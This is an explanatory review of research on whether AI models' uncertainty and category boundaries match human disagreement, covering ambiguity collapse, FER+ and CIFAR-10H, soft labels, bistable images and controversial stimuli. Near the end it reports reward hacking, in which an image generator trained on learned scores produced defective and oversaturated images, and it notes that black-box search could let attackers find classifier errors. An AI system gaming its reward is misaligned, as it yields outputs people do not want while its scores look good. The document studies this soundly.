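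Three coders are too few to show whether the models split in the right proportions. Three people drawn at random would disagree on 75% of texts that divide the population evenly and on about 38% of texts that divide it 85 to 15. So when the coders split on a text, the population could be evenly divided or mostly in agreement.

### Do models settle ambiguity too readily?

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT, instead of having people review each book, to screen its catalogue and comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give this as an example of people letting a language model decide what a contested term means. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to settle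 its meaning. Their definition covers words with several senses, such as "harmful", and words with vague boundaries, such as "tall".

People and institutions settle meanings all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. They see three differences:

- Models are cheap and always available, so one model's habits affect a huge number of decisions.
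- Users may treat a fluent answer as final, where they would treat a friend's opinion as something to think about.
- A court or medical body gives reasons under its own name, and people can appeal against its decision, while a model's interpretation usually comes with no such procedure.

Their argument is conceptual, and the experiments support it only in part. The near-unanimous answer of 24 hours' notice shows many models interpreting a vague standard in the same way, but with other rules the outcome depends on the model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether responses complied with broadly worded rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. This could happen even if each model rarely dissented, since five models that each dissented independently 13% of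 the time would produce the same result. But for a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%, which on the same assumption would require each model to dissent about a third of the time. A developer who used only one of these models as a judge would not see the disagreement.

Models may choose one category for an ambiguous case because people ask them for a single answer. Asking for percentages instead often brings their answers closer to the split among people, as Wang and Li found with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Training on human labels can also help, as RoBERTa's results suggest and as Wu and colleagues found when they trained a model on the full distribution of labels.

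Simpler corrections have achieved less. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues learned how often people used the label when a model used it at a given rate, then adjusted the models' outputs accordingly. The best adjustments cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models but by only about 1% for Qwen3-8B. In the Pennsylvania State experiment, asking models to answer as people of different nationalities barely changed their emotion clouds. Giving them personalities loosened the clouds, but the personalities with the strongest effect also made the ratings less like people's.

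The Pennsylvania State researchers also followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training. Its clouds were tighter than people's from the first stage, when it learned to predict text. The gaps between emotions grew most in a later stage that used a lot of reasoning material. The final training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, had little effect on the tightness or the gaps. On this evidence from one small model, changing only the final stage might not be enough to bring a model's boundaries closer to people's.

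Training a model on distributions of human answers also requires collecting those answers. A model can learn from labelled Reddit comments how annotators split between annoyance and disapproval, but there are no labels for cases nobody has thought of. Correctly reporting a 60–40 split also doesn't settle who should decide, which is part of what worries Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving doubtful texts unlabelled and reporting a range. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly contain moral rhetoric, 50 clearly do not and 20 are doubtful, they would report that between 30% and 50% contain it. They suggest using disagreement among several models to find the doubtful texts, and having people check a random sample to correct the estimate. A moderation system cannot use this approach for a single post because it has to leave the post up, take it down or send it to a person.

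## Are image classifiers uncertain about the images that divide people?

Engineers usually use a system's own uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a person. This works only if the system is uncertain about the same cases as people are. Two collections of images allow a direct test because they record many people's labels for each image.

The first dataset, CIFAR-10H, covers 10,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, deer and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers pick a label for 200 images each, which gave about 51 labels per image. They chose tiny pictures partly because people rarely disagree about sharp ones.

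The second, FER+, contains about 35,000 small greyscale photographs of faces. For *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten workers to give each face one of eight labels, such as happiness, fear or neutral. Smaller groups gave unstable results, with the majority of three workers matching the majority of all ten only 46% of the time.

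People disagree about images in CIFAR-10H and FER+ for different reasons. Each CIFAR-10H photograph shows a definite object, so most real doubt about what it shows comes from poor visual evidence. FER+ has no reference labels apart from people's votes, and its disputed faces are closer to borderline cases.

### Eight classifiers and two sets of votes

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight small classifiers on both collections. All were versions of ResNet, EfficientNet or MobileNetV3, designs that date from 2019 or earlier, and each learned from a single label per image. Singh and Pakrashi measured human disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is the same whichever labels people favoured, and compared it with the entropy of each model's probabilities.

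| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Models unanimous | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| Models unanimous, people not | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Correlation with human disagreement, single models | 0.24–0.35 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Correlation, average entropy of all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Singh and Pakrashi call the images in the third row a critical failure case because people find them ambiguous but the models classify them confidently. On CIFAR-10H, the models also usually agreed with each other on images that divided people. All eight models were unanimous on 93% of the images that people agreed about and on 78% of the others. The difference was larger on FER+, where the figures were 81% and 46%.

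### How much of the disagreement is carelessness?

Each image received 51 votes, so one accidental click is enough to end unanimity. If each person clicks a wrong label 1% of the time, the chance that all 51 label a clear image correctly is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. At an error rate of 2%, the chance is 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, which is almost exactly the share of images on which people were unanimous. A collection with no ambiguous images could therefore have produced the same share.

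Workers who labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes could plausibly have mislabelled 2% of them by accident. Peterson and colleagues checked the workers' attention with obvious images, but excluded only those who got fewer than 75% of these images right.

Careless clicks don't explain all the dissenting votes, because those votes tended to go to similar animals, such as horses for deer and dogs for cats, and careless clicks would be more scattered. But most of the disputed images must have had only one or two dissenting votes out of 51. Singh and Pakrashi report that most had an entropy well below the collection's average of 0.075, on a scale from 0 to 1, and three dissenting votes would put an image above that average.

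The comparison is also uneven because it includes 51 people but only eight models. Eight people who each made mistakes 2% of the time would all agree on 85% of clear images, about as often as the eight models did. The 50.4% figure therefore greatly overstates how many images in CIFAR-10H are ambiguous.

The FER+ figure is more reliable. Ten people with a 2% slip rate would be unanimous on 82% of clear faces, far more than the actual 28%. Slips alone could explain the 28% only if people made them about 12% of the time. Comparing ten people with eight models is also much fairer, although the 33.5% still includes faces with a single dissenting vote.

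A stricter definition of ambiguity would avoid much of this problem. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, collected up to 33 judgments per case on whether a label fitted an image, and called a case ambiguous only if neither "yes" nor "no" won a supermajority. By that rule, 4,104 of 10,668 cases (38%) were ambiguous, including more than half of those labelled "bird". The share would probably be lower for ordinary photographs, because volunteers had picked these images as likely to fool a classifier.

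Slips affect the correlations less, because a 50–1 vote counts as less doubtful than a 30–21 vote. But these are rank correlations, so they depend on the order of the images, which slips scramble among the clear ones. Suppose a tenth of the images are truly ambiguous and slips put the rest in random order. If a model's uncertainty separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the images at random within each group, its correlation with human disagreement would be only about 0.27. That is within the range Singh and Pakrashi found on CIFAR-10H, so the low correlations there may reflect the votes as much as the classifiers.

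The FER+ correlations are better evidence that these classifiers' uncertainty only partly matches people's. But Singh and Pakrashi do not report a noise ceiling for either collection, and with only ten votes per face it would be below 1.

### Do newer models do better?

A newer model does somewhat better on the same faces. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five copies of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on unlabelled images, on the majority labels in FER+. The copies' average entropy correlated at 0.66 with human disagreement, compared with 0.57 for the eight older classifiers. The comparison is approximate because Inoshita and Ueno measured disagreement as the share of votes against the most popular label. When they compared a face from the fifth that most divided people with one of the other faces,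 entropy was higher for the more disputed face 93% of the time.

Singh and Pakrashi blame the weak alignment they found on training with single labels, which give a model no information about ambiguity. But the DINOv2 copies were not trained on split votes either. They may have learned which faces are doubtful because similar faces in the training data had different majority labels.

No one seems to have published this test for current multimodal models, which take both images and text. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H with CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP-2, which match images with text. But it instead checks whether the distribution of human labels falls within a range of distributions that each model predicts.

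The closest test is in *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026). They asked students to act out emojis on video, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and had about 30 other students rate how well each of several labels fitted each video. Models then rated the 300 most ambiguous videos 25 times each. Azari and colleagues counted a person's ratings as covered if at least one of the model's 25 answers came close to them. A model that reproduced the human distribution should cover more than 95% of people's ratings.

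GPT-5.6-Terra, with reasoning turned off, covered 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 56%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, did best with 76%. Asking for a different personality each time raised the first two scores to 56% and 63% but lowered Qwen's to 58%. The scores were no better overall on the 300 least ambiguous videos, so the models did not fail only where people disagreed most. This experiment shows that the models' answers varied in the wrong way, but it doesn't show whether the models were least certain about the videos that most divided people.

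*More Accurate, Less Human*, another recent test, looks at mistakes instead of uncertainty. It compared 45 models, including current multimodal ones, with ten people at naming objects from their silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched people on which images they got wrong about as consistently as people matched one another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. Shared mistakes are only an indirect sign of shared uncertainty, because a model can be uncertain and still be right.

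### Training on people's votes

Developers can also teach a model where people disagree. Suppose seven people call a face surprised and three call it afraid. Standard training uses only the majority label, "surprise", and rewards the model for approaching certainty. Training on the human label distribution uses the shares instead. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the target share for label i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. If the target is "surprise" alone, a prediction of 99% surprise has a loss of 0.01 and a prediction of 70% has a loss of 0.36. If the target is the 70–30 split, the 99% prediction has a loss of 1.39 and the 70–30 prediction has a loss of 0.61, so training pushes the model towards the 70–30 prediction.

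Barsoum and colleagues found that training on the FER+ votes in this way also raised a network's accuracy in predicting the majority label by over one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues then tried this method on CIFAR-10H with eight network designs of the time. For one version of ResNet, the cross-entropy between people's labels and the network's predictions on new images was 0.65 after further training on single labels and 0.35 after further training on people's votes.

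The votes on each individual image mattered. Training on the average human distribution for each category, so that every cat image had the same target, gave 0.44. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 0.40. Across the eight designs, networks trained on people's votes were also much less confident when wrong, and their average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%.

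Collecting many votes also corrects labels that were wrong to begin with, though, and a network might improve for that reason alone. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a synthetic set called Ambiguous-MNIST. Its makers had used one neural network to blend pairs of digits and another to supply the label probabilities.

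Pavlovic and colleagues showed people a selection of images from both sets, including many difficult ones. For each digit from 0 to 9, people could say that the image showed it, that it didn't, or that they were unsure. About six people judged each image. Their majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST digits but about 33% of the synthetic ones. People disagreed with each other about four fifths of the synthetic digits, so these images were ambiguous to people too, but often not in the way their labels implied.

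Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small networks on either the synthetic label probabilities, people's majority labels or the full distributions of people's labels. The table gives the results for LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on new synthetic digits. An answer counts as correct if it matches the human majority.

| Trained on | Accuracy where people agreed | Accuracy where people disagreed | Divergence from people where they disagreed |
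|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic probabilities | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority labels | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human distributions | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. On images where people agreed, most of the gain in accuracy came from correcting the labels. On images where they disagreed, correcting the labels and using the full distributions contributed equally to accuracy, and both brought the network's probabilities much closer to people's. On the MNIST digits that divided people, new majority labels did not help LeNet, but the distributions added 2.9 points.

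A developer relying on the synthetic labels would have seen none of this, because by those labels the first network was 88% accurate on the disputed digits. Its confidence on the training images was almost unrelated to how unsure people were about them (a correlation of −0.08). For the network trained on human distributions, the correlation was −0.67.

The networks were small and the images simple, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for natural photographs. Still, six careful judgments per image were enough to produce these gains, far fewer than the 51 in CIFAR-10H.

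### Knowing when to ask a person

If a model is uncertain about the same images as people, its confidence can be used to choose which cases to send for review. Even the eight older classifiers were of some use for this. Singh and Pakrashi's figures imply that people disagreed about three times as much over CIFAR-10H images when the models' average confidence was 0.95 or lower as when it was higher, and about twice as much over faces. They point out that a good deal of disagreement remains above 0.95, so a confidence threshold would miss many disputed images, but it would do much better than choosing images at random.

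Whether those misses matter depends on the task. Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which the models were unanimous and people were not, most of the models got only eight wrong. A confident, correct answer about a blurred cat is hardly a failure. Singh and Pakrashi reply that nobody knows the right answer when a system is in use, so an uncertainty estimate that departs from human judgment could do harm. Their argument is more convincing for faces, where there is no independent right answer, than for photographs of cats.

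In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) tested deferral on video clips of faces, each with ten votes. Four existing models had about the right level of confidence when people agreed, but became increasingly overconfident as disagreement grew. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the vote counts, and its predictions of how much people would disagree about new clips correlated at 0.52 with their actual disagreement.

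The system combined this prediction with other warning signs, such as poor image quality, to decide which clips to leave unanswered. Its error rate was 10.8%, averaged over every possible share of clips it might answer. A similar model that learned only the vote shares and relied on its own confidence had an error rate of 12.8%. But one existing model reached 11.0% without learning from disagreement, because it was better at recognizing expressions. The argument for tracking human doubt is therefore stronger when the aim is to consult people about contested cases than when it is only to avoid errors.

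A single uncertainty score also doesn't distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. Inoshita and Ueno tried to separate the two by measuring novelty as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions of their five DINOv2 copies.

Suppose two copies of a classifier each give a face a 50% chance of being happy and a 50% chance of being neutral. Their predictions are identical, so the novelty score is 0, and the average entropy of 1 bit marks the face as doubtful. If one copy instead gives a 100% chance of happy and the other a 100% chance of neutral, the average entropy is 0 and the novelty score is 1. The copies have learned different rules, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the face.

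Inoshita and Ueno's system rejects images with a high novelty score and reports the ambiguity of the other doubtful faces. When both systems rejected unfamiliar images at the same rate, it kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a system with a single score. But the novelty score was far from a clean measure of novelty. It correlated at 0.59 with human disagreement, close to the 0.66 for average entropy. When a clean face was compared with one badly degraded by noise, blur or similar damage, the score was higher for the degraded face only about 70% of the time. Degraded photographs are also a fairly mild kind of novelty. All five copies could share a mistaken rule, such as telling wolves from foxes by the colour of the ground, and a wolf on grass would then get a low novelty score.

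When people disagree about which emotion a face shows, reporting that the face is ambiguous may be more useful than sending it to one reviewer. If people are evenly split between fear and surprise, the reviewer's answer only adds one more opinion.

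## What do images built to be ambiguous, or to divide models, reveal?

Collections such as FER+ contain ambiguous images that turned up by chance, but researchers can also build images for the purpose. Some build images that divide people, such as a picture halfway between a duck and a rabbit. Others build controversial stimuli, which two models confidently classify differently. The two kinds are easy to confuse, but a controversial stimulus may be perfectly clear to people. If one model labels a picture "lion", another labels it "race car", and everybody sees a lion, the picture exposes an error in the second model but is not a borderline case.

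### From duck to rabbit

In 1899 the psychologist Joseph Jastrow published a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, built a graded series of images around the same idea. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. It first turns a prompt into an embedding with the help of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Hu and colleagues mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

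mixture = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

Combining five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, ten random starting points, and six settings of the guidance scale gave 300 images. The guidance scale controls how closely the generator follows its prompt.

Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), labelled the same images. These classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, so Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities over the two duck labels and over the three rabbit labels, then rescaled the two averages to sum to 1. They drew random answers from these probabilities to simulate 19 participants per classifier.

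Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each real and simulated participant to find the boundary position and slope.

| Guidance scale | People's boundary (α) | Classifiers' boundaries (α) | People's slope | Classifiers' slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.36–0.43 | 3.9 | 3.2–5.7 |
| 7.5 | 0.48 | 0.40–0.46 | 6.4 | 7.1–8.5 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.43–0.46 | 6.8 | 3.9–9.0 |

The slope is the change in the share of "rabbit" answers per unit of α at the boundary. With a slope of 6.4, raising α by 0.01 there adds about six percentage points to that share.

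At every guidance scale, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower α than people did. This gap has a large effect near the boundary, even though it looks small. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the fitted curves imply that ResNet-50 would label an image "rabbit" about 87% of the time when people were evenly split on it.

The classifiers' curves were also steeper than people's, except for AlexNet's, which was flatter at three of the six guidance scales. The evidence on slopes is weaker than the evidence on positions, though, partly because several of the reported confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. For example, people's slope is given as 6.4, with an interval of 4.4 to 5.9. Hu and colleagues also point out that people's curves may be flatter because people get tired.

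### Whose midpoint?

Hu and colleagues describe people as less biased than the classifiers because people's boundary was closer to 0.5. But 0.5 is the midpoint between two CLIP embeddings, and an image made from an even mixture may not look equally like a duck and a rabbit. If the generator tended to make such images look slightly more like rabbits, an ideal observer would also switch labels before 0.5.

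The difference between people and classifiers is more informative because both judged the same images, so moving the midpoint would shift all their biases by the same amount without affecting the difference. The difference is between 0.02 and 0.13 units of α, which has no obvious meaning outside this series.

The difference could also come from which labels were counted. ImageNet's two duck labels are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". If a hybrid looked like another kind of bird, a classifier might put probability on labels that Hu and colleagues did not count, which would reduce the duck's share. They also tested the classifiers on images made from the pure prompts, and seven classifiers got all 120 right while AlexNet got 119. So the classifiers can recognize generated ducks, but this check does not rule out a labelling problem with the hybrids.

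Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with twenty other people, using elephants and rabbits as the categories. This time the classifiers' boundaries were closer to people's, and AlexNet's was shifted towards "elephant". A classifier's boundary can evidently be well placed for one pair of categories and badly placed for another.

### Multimodal models and the duck-rabbit

Hu and colleagues did not test multimodal models, but Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues did in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026). They showed the duck-rabbit to five small models from the LLaVA family. Because the models may have seen this famous drawing in training, the researchers also generated 50 images designed to look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit after a quarter turn.

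Rotating the drawing slightly changed a model's preferred answer from a bird to a rabbit. Adding the hint "It's Easter" to the prompt also made rabbit-related answers more likely, which fits older findings about people. The same kind of hint had almost no effect on answers about an unambiguous picture of a duck, so the wording mattered only when the image was ambiguous.

The models nearly always named a single animal. For generated images near the boundary, they gave about 10% probability to answers naming more than one animal, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck next to a rabbit. The models seem to treat the ambiguous figure as one object with two possible identities. When asked how many objects were in the image, they answered "1" with a probability of at least 0.88. In one model, Takatsuki and colleagues replaced small parts of the internal representation of an ambiguous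 image with parts from a two-animal picture. Some of these changes made the model more likely both to count two objects and to list a second animal.

People also tend to report one animal at a time, but a model's written answer that names only one animal can hide an ambiguity that shows up in its probabilities. Takatsuki and colleagues compared the models with earlier findings about people and did not test people on the generated images, so the experiment does not show whether the models' boundaries lie where people's do.

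### Images from a network's own boundary

Researchers can also start from a classifier and search for images it classifies with low confidence. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this with five small networks trained on MNIST digits. They steered an image generator until one network gave two digits, such as 3 and 7, roughly equal probability, or until one network confidently classified the image as a 3 and another confidently classified it as a 7. Each method produced half of their collection, variMNIST. To keep the images from turning into noise, they used a generator trained on real handwriting and another model that predicted whether people would accept an image as a digit.

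About 400 people named the digits in these images. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who failed attention checks, which left 246 people and about 19,950 images, with roughly six answers per image.

For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Random answers would fall on those two digits only 20% of the time, so the images clearly limited what people saw. However, these images include some on which almost everyone chose the same digit. The entropy of people's answers was close to zero for about half of all the images. So in many cases people almost all agreed on an image that left one network undecided or that two networks classified differently.

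Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if each intended digit got at least 10% of the answers, so with six answers, one vote for the second digit was enough. Even by this lenient standard, less than 3% of the images aimed at 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8 divided people, compared with more than 35% of those aimed at 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9. A network can therefore have a boundary between 7 and 8 that corresponds to almost nothing in human perception.

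Training on people's answers raised accuracy in predicting those answers by about 20 percentage points across the networks. For one network, a small version of VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74 on images left out of training.

### Do the images reveal differences between individuals?

Wei and colleagues then trained a separate copy of each network on each person's answers. This raised accuracy in predicting that person's other answers by about five more points, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. The gains were mostly on images that divided people, where individual boundaries should matter. Some of the improvement may come from habits such as overusing one key, since people could stay in the experiment after misidentifying three of ten ordinary digits.

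They also sorted people into eight clusters and found that a network trained on one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. This is weak evidence that there are eight types of perceiver, because they used those same predictions to form the clusters.

In a second, more direct test of the individual networks, 18 people each judged 500 images in a laboratory, and Wei and colleagues trained a network on each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of people, they generated about 180 images intended to make one person see one digit and the other see another. The two people split between the intended digits on about three percentage points more of these images than of the original ones. When they did split, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 percentage points more often than with the original images.

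The original images were not tailored to these particular people, so about half of their answers should have gone in the intended direction by chance. If so, the new images raised that share to roughly 62%. This suggests that some differences between people are stable enough to predict, but the images only slightly influenced any one person's answers.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied a similar method to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 people. Most of the faces produced some disagreement. Training the networks on individuals' responses added only 1 to 3.5 points of accuracy, so most of what the networks learned about these faces was common to the group.

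### Making two models disagree

Tal Golan and two colleagues introduced the method of pitting models against each other in *Controversial stimuli*. They started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise a score. For an image meant to look like a 7 to model A and a 3 to model B, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
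- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.03 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80, which is 1 minus B's 0.20 for a 7. Golan's team accepted scores of at least 0.75. Because the score is the smallest of the numbers compared, it is high only when both models are confident and contradict each other.

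When two models classify an image differently, at least one must be wrong about what people see, and both may be. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, another member of the team, makes this point in a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. Both are wrong, for example, if one classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7 when people see nothing in it.

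One study compared nine digit classifiers, using 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, and they could reject all ten. When two standard classifiers disagreed, the image was usually meaningless to people. Training one of the classifiers on pictures of things other than digits did not solve this problem.

The result was different for generative classifiers, which learn what images of each digit look like, not only how to tell the digits apart. When the team designed images to make a generative classifier and a standard one disagree, people almost always recognized a digit, and it was the one the generative classifier had chosen. In a second experiment with small photographs, the best of seven models combined the two approaches. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

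On the ordinary digits, however, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones did. A researcher who had tested only ordinary digits would have ranked the models differently.

### Four robust classifiers

Unrecognizable images are a somewhat unfair test, because standard classifiers learn to tell lions from race cars but not to tell either from nonsense. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore looked for controversial images that contain recognizable objects. They tested four ImageNet classifiers that were adversarially trained, meaning trained to keep the same answer when an image's pixels are changed slightly. Earlier research had found that this training makes models resemble human vision in some respects.

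Reznik and colleagues searched for images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 images at a time, measured how confidently the two classifiers disagreed about each, and based the next set on the best ones. The categories were two kinds of land vehicle, a ship, a plane, a bird, a frog, a dog and a lion. For every pair of models and every pair of categories, they kept the most controversial images, 1,008 in total.

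Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two models' labels, and each image got ten judgments. People mostly agreed with one another. A person's answer matched the majority of the other nine people who judged the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The models did far worse on the images made to target them. ResNet-101 matched people's answers 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%.

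### Why the average had to be 50%

The design of the experiment fixed the average of these four figures at 50%, so the low average doesn't show that the models agree poorly with people. The two targeted models give opposite answers to every image, and each person has to choose one of those answers, so every human answer matches exactly one of the two models. If 70% of people's answers match one model, 30% match the other, and the average is always 50%. The same holds across all four models, and the reported figures do average exactly 50%.

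Two models that each agree with people on 99% of ordinary photographs would still match people half the time, on average, on images selected because the models contradict each other. The 50% average therefore doesn't measure how often the models go wrong on other images.

The individual scores could have been very different, though. Suppose ResNet-101 had matched 86% of people's answers. Each of the other three models would then have matched 14% on the images that pitted it against ResNet-101. If those three had matched people equally often, each would have scored 50% on the images that pitted it against the other two, and 38% overall. The four models' scores would still have averaged 50%.

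To confirm this, Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers using one model's probabilities, and that model scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images targeting it. The real scores therefore show that none of the four models was much closer to people than the others. Comparisons within pairs are consistent with this. People sided with either model 42.1% to 57.9% of the time, and no split differed significantly from even.

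The same caution applies to the images on which all ten people agreed. The models scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on these images, which Reznik and colleagues take as evidence that the mismatch persists when people have no doubt. But each unanimous answer also matches exactly one of the two models, so the average score, weighted by each model's number of images, is again 50% by construction.

The experiment is informative because people usually agreed with one another. If they had been guessing, the models would also have averaged 50%, and nobody would have learned anything about the models. Because people agreed, for most of the images at least one model chose a category that most people rejected, often with high confidence. Many of these images are novel but clear to people, like the wolf on grass.

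### Models that were not targets

The 50% constraint does not apply to models that were not used to make an image. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four models on images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Many of the errors on targeted images were therefore specific to the model that the search had exploited.

They also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers on all 1,008 images. On average, a model matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Measured from chance, the models got a little over halfway to the level of agreement between people. The best model matched people 73.2% of the time. The models matched one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a single alternative way of dividing up the images.

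This is the experiment's best evidence of a general gap between models and people, but the images are still unusually hard for models of this kind. A classifier similar to one of the targeted models will tend to make the same mistakes, and several of the 17 classifiers used versions of the targeted models' designs. Agreement on ordinary photographs would almost certainly be higher.

Models that were more resistant to pixel changes did not agree more with people, and neither did models that were larger or more accurate on ordinary images. With only 17 models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. But there is good reason to expect little connection between resistance to pixel changes and agreement with people, because adversarial training controls what a model does very close to its training photographs, and these images can lie far from any of them.

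### Would a deployed system ever meet such images?

One possible objection is that nobody will photograph one of these objects by accident. Reznik and colleagues began with 2,688 searches, each of which could examine up to 11,000 images, for a total of up to about 30 million. The images they kept show that certain errors exist, but not how common they are. A classifier used to sort holiday photographs could be wrong about thousands of such images and never be given one.

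Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking for existing images on which models disagree. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a notice about a recent review of the method, mentions selecting controversial stimuli as well as designing them. But Golan's team argued that natural images are not enough, because a flexible model can learn to match people's labels on familiar kinds of image while using quite different features from the ones people use.

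Some people also search for errors. The evolutionary method needs only a model's output probabilities, so an attacker who doesn't know how a commercial system works could still use the method on it if the system outputs those probabilities.

Optimization can create the same problem without an attacker. Developers often train one model to produce whatever another model scores highly. Suppose the scoring model mistakenly gives one image in 10,000 a score higher than any it gives to a good image. A system that generated 10,000 random images and kept the one with the highest score would end up with a mistake 63% of the time, and one that generated 50,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. An error that is very rare in ordinary tests can therefore make up most of the output of a system that selects for high scores.

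In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, to get high scores from models that rate how much people would like an image or how well it fits its prompt. The resulting images included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. People can easily see that something is wrong with such images, but the scoring models often didn't give them lower scores. Across 202 pairs, each with one defective image and one without the defect, a model of human preferences scored the image without the defect higher only 108 times. A model that checks whether the requested objects are present gave both images the same score 143 times.

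It is less clear that the training caused the defects. On a separate benchmark, Janus-Pro's realism score rose from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48 after training with the existing scoring models. It rose further, to between 0.56 and 0.58, when Hong and colleagues added a score that penalized defects. Training with the existing models may therefore have left many defects in place because those models did not penalize them.

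The colours are better evidence that optimization can lead a system away from what people want. The preference model tends to favour vivid images, and a generator trained on its scores produced colours so saturated that the images looked unrealistic.

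## Does closer agreement with people predict better generalization?

Researchers found the errors on controversial images by searching for them, and no search covers every case. Developers would rather have a score that predicts such errors. If models that agree more closely with people on a test also do better on unfamiliar cases, the agreement score could partly indicate how a model will do on cases nobody has tried.

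The easiest test is to measure how closely many finished models agree with people and check whether the closest ones also do best on new tasks. A correlation found this way can mislead, because something else, such as more training data, may improve both agreement and generalization. Deliberately raising a model's agreement and checking whether it generalizes better is more convincing, although the training that raises agreement may also help in other ways. A developer would learn most if researchers measured agreement on one set of cases, used it to predict what the model would do on held-out cases, and then checked the prediction.

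### A U-shaped relation

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave an early theoretical reason to expect a link between agreement and generalization. They imagine a teacher who sees a new object and tells a student where it belongs by answering questions such as "Is it more like a chair or a rug?" They measure representational alignment as the share of such questions that the teacher and student would answer the same way.

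If the two always agree, each answer gives the student one bit of information. If they agree only with probability a, some answers point the wrong way, and the information that gets through is

information per answer = 1 − H(a)

where H is the entropy of a two-way split. An answer is worth 0.53 bits at 90% agreement, 0.12 bits at 70% and nothing at 50%. At 10% agreement it is worth 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers come out reversed can simply reverse them. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest when alignment is very high or very low, and hardest in between.

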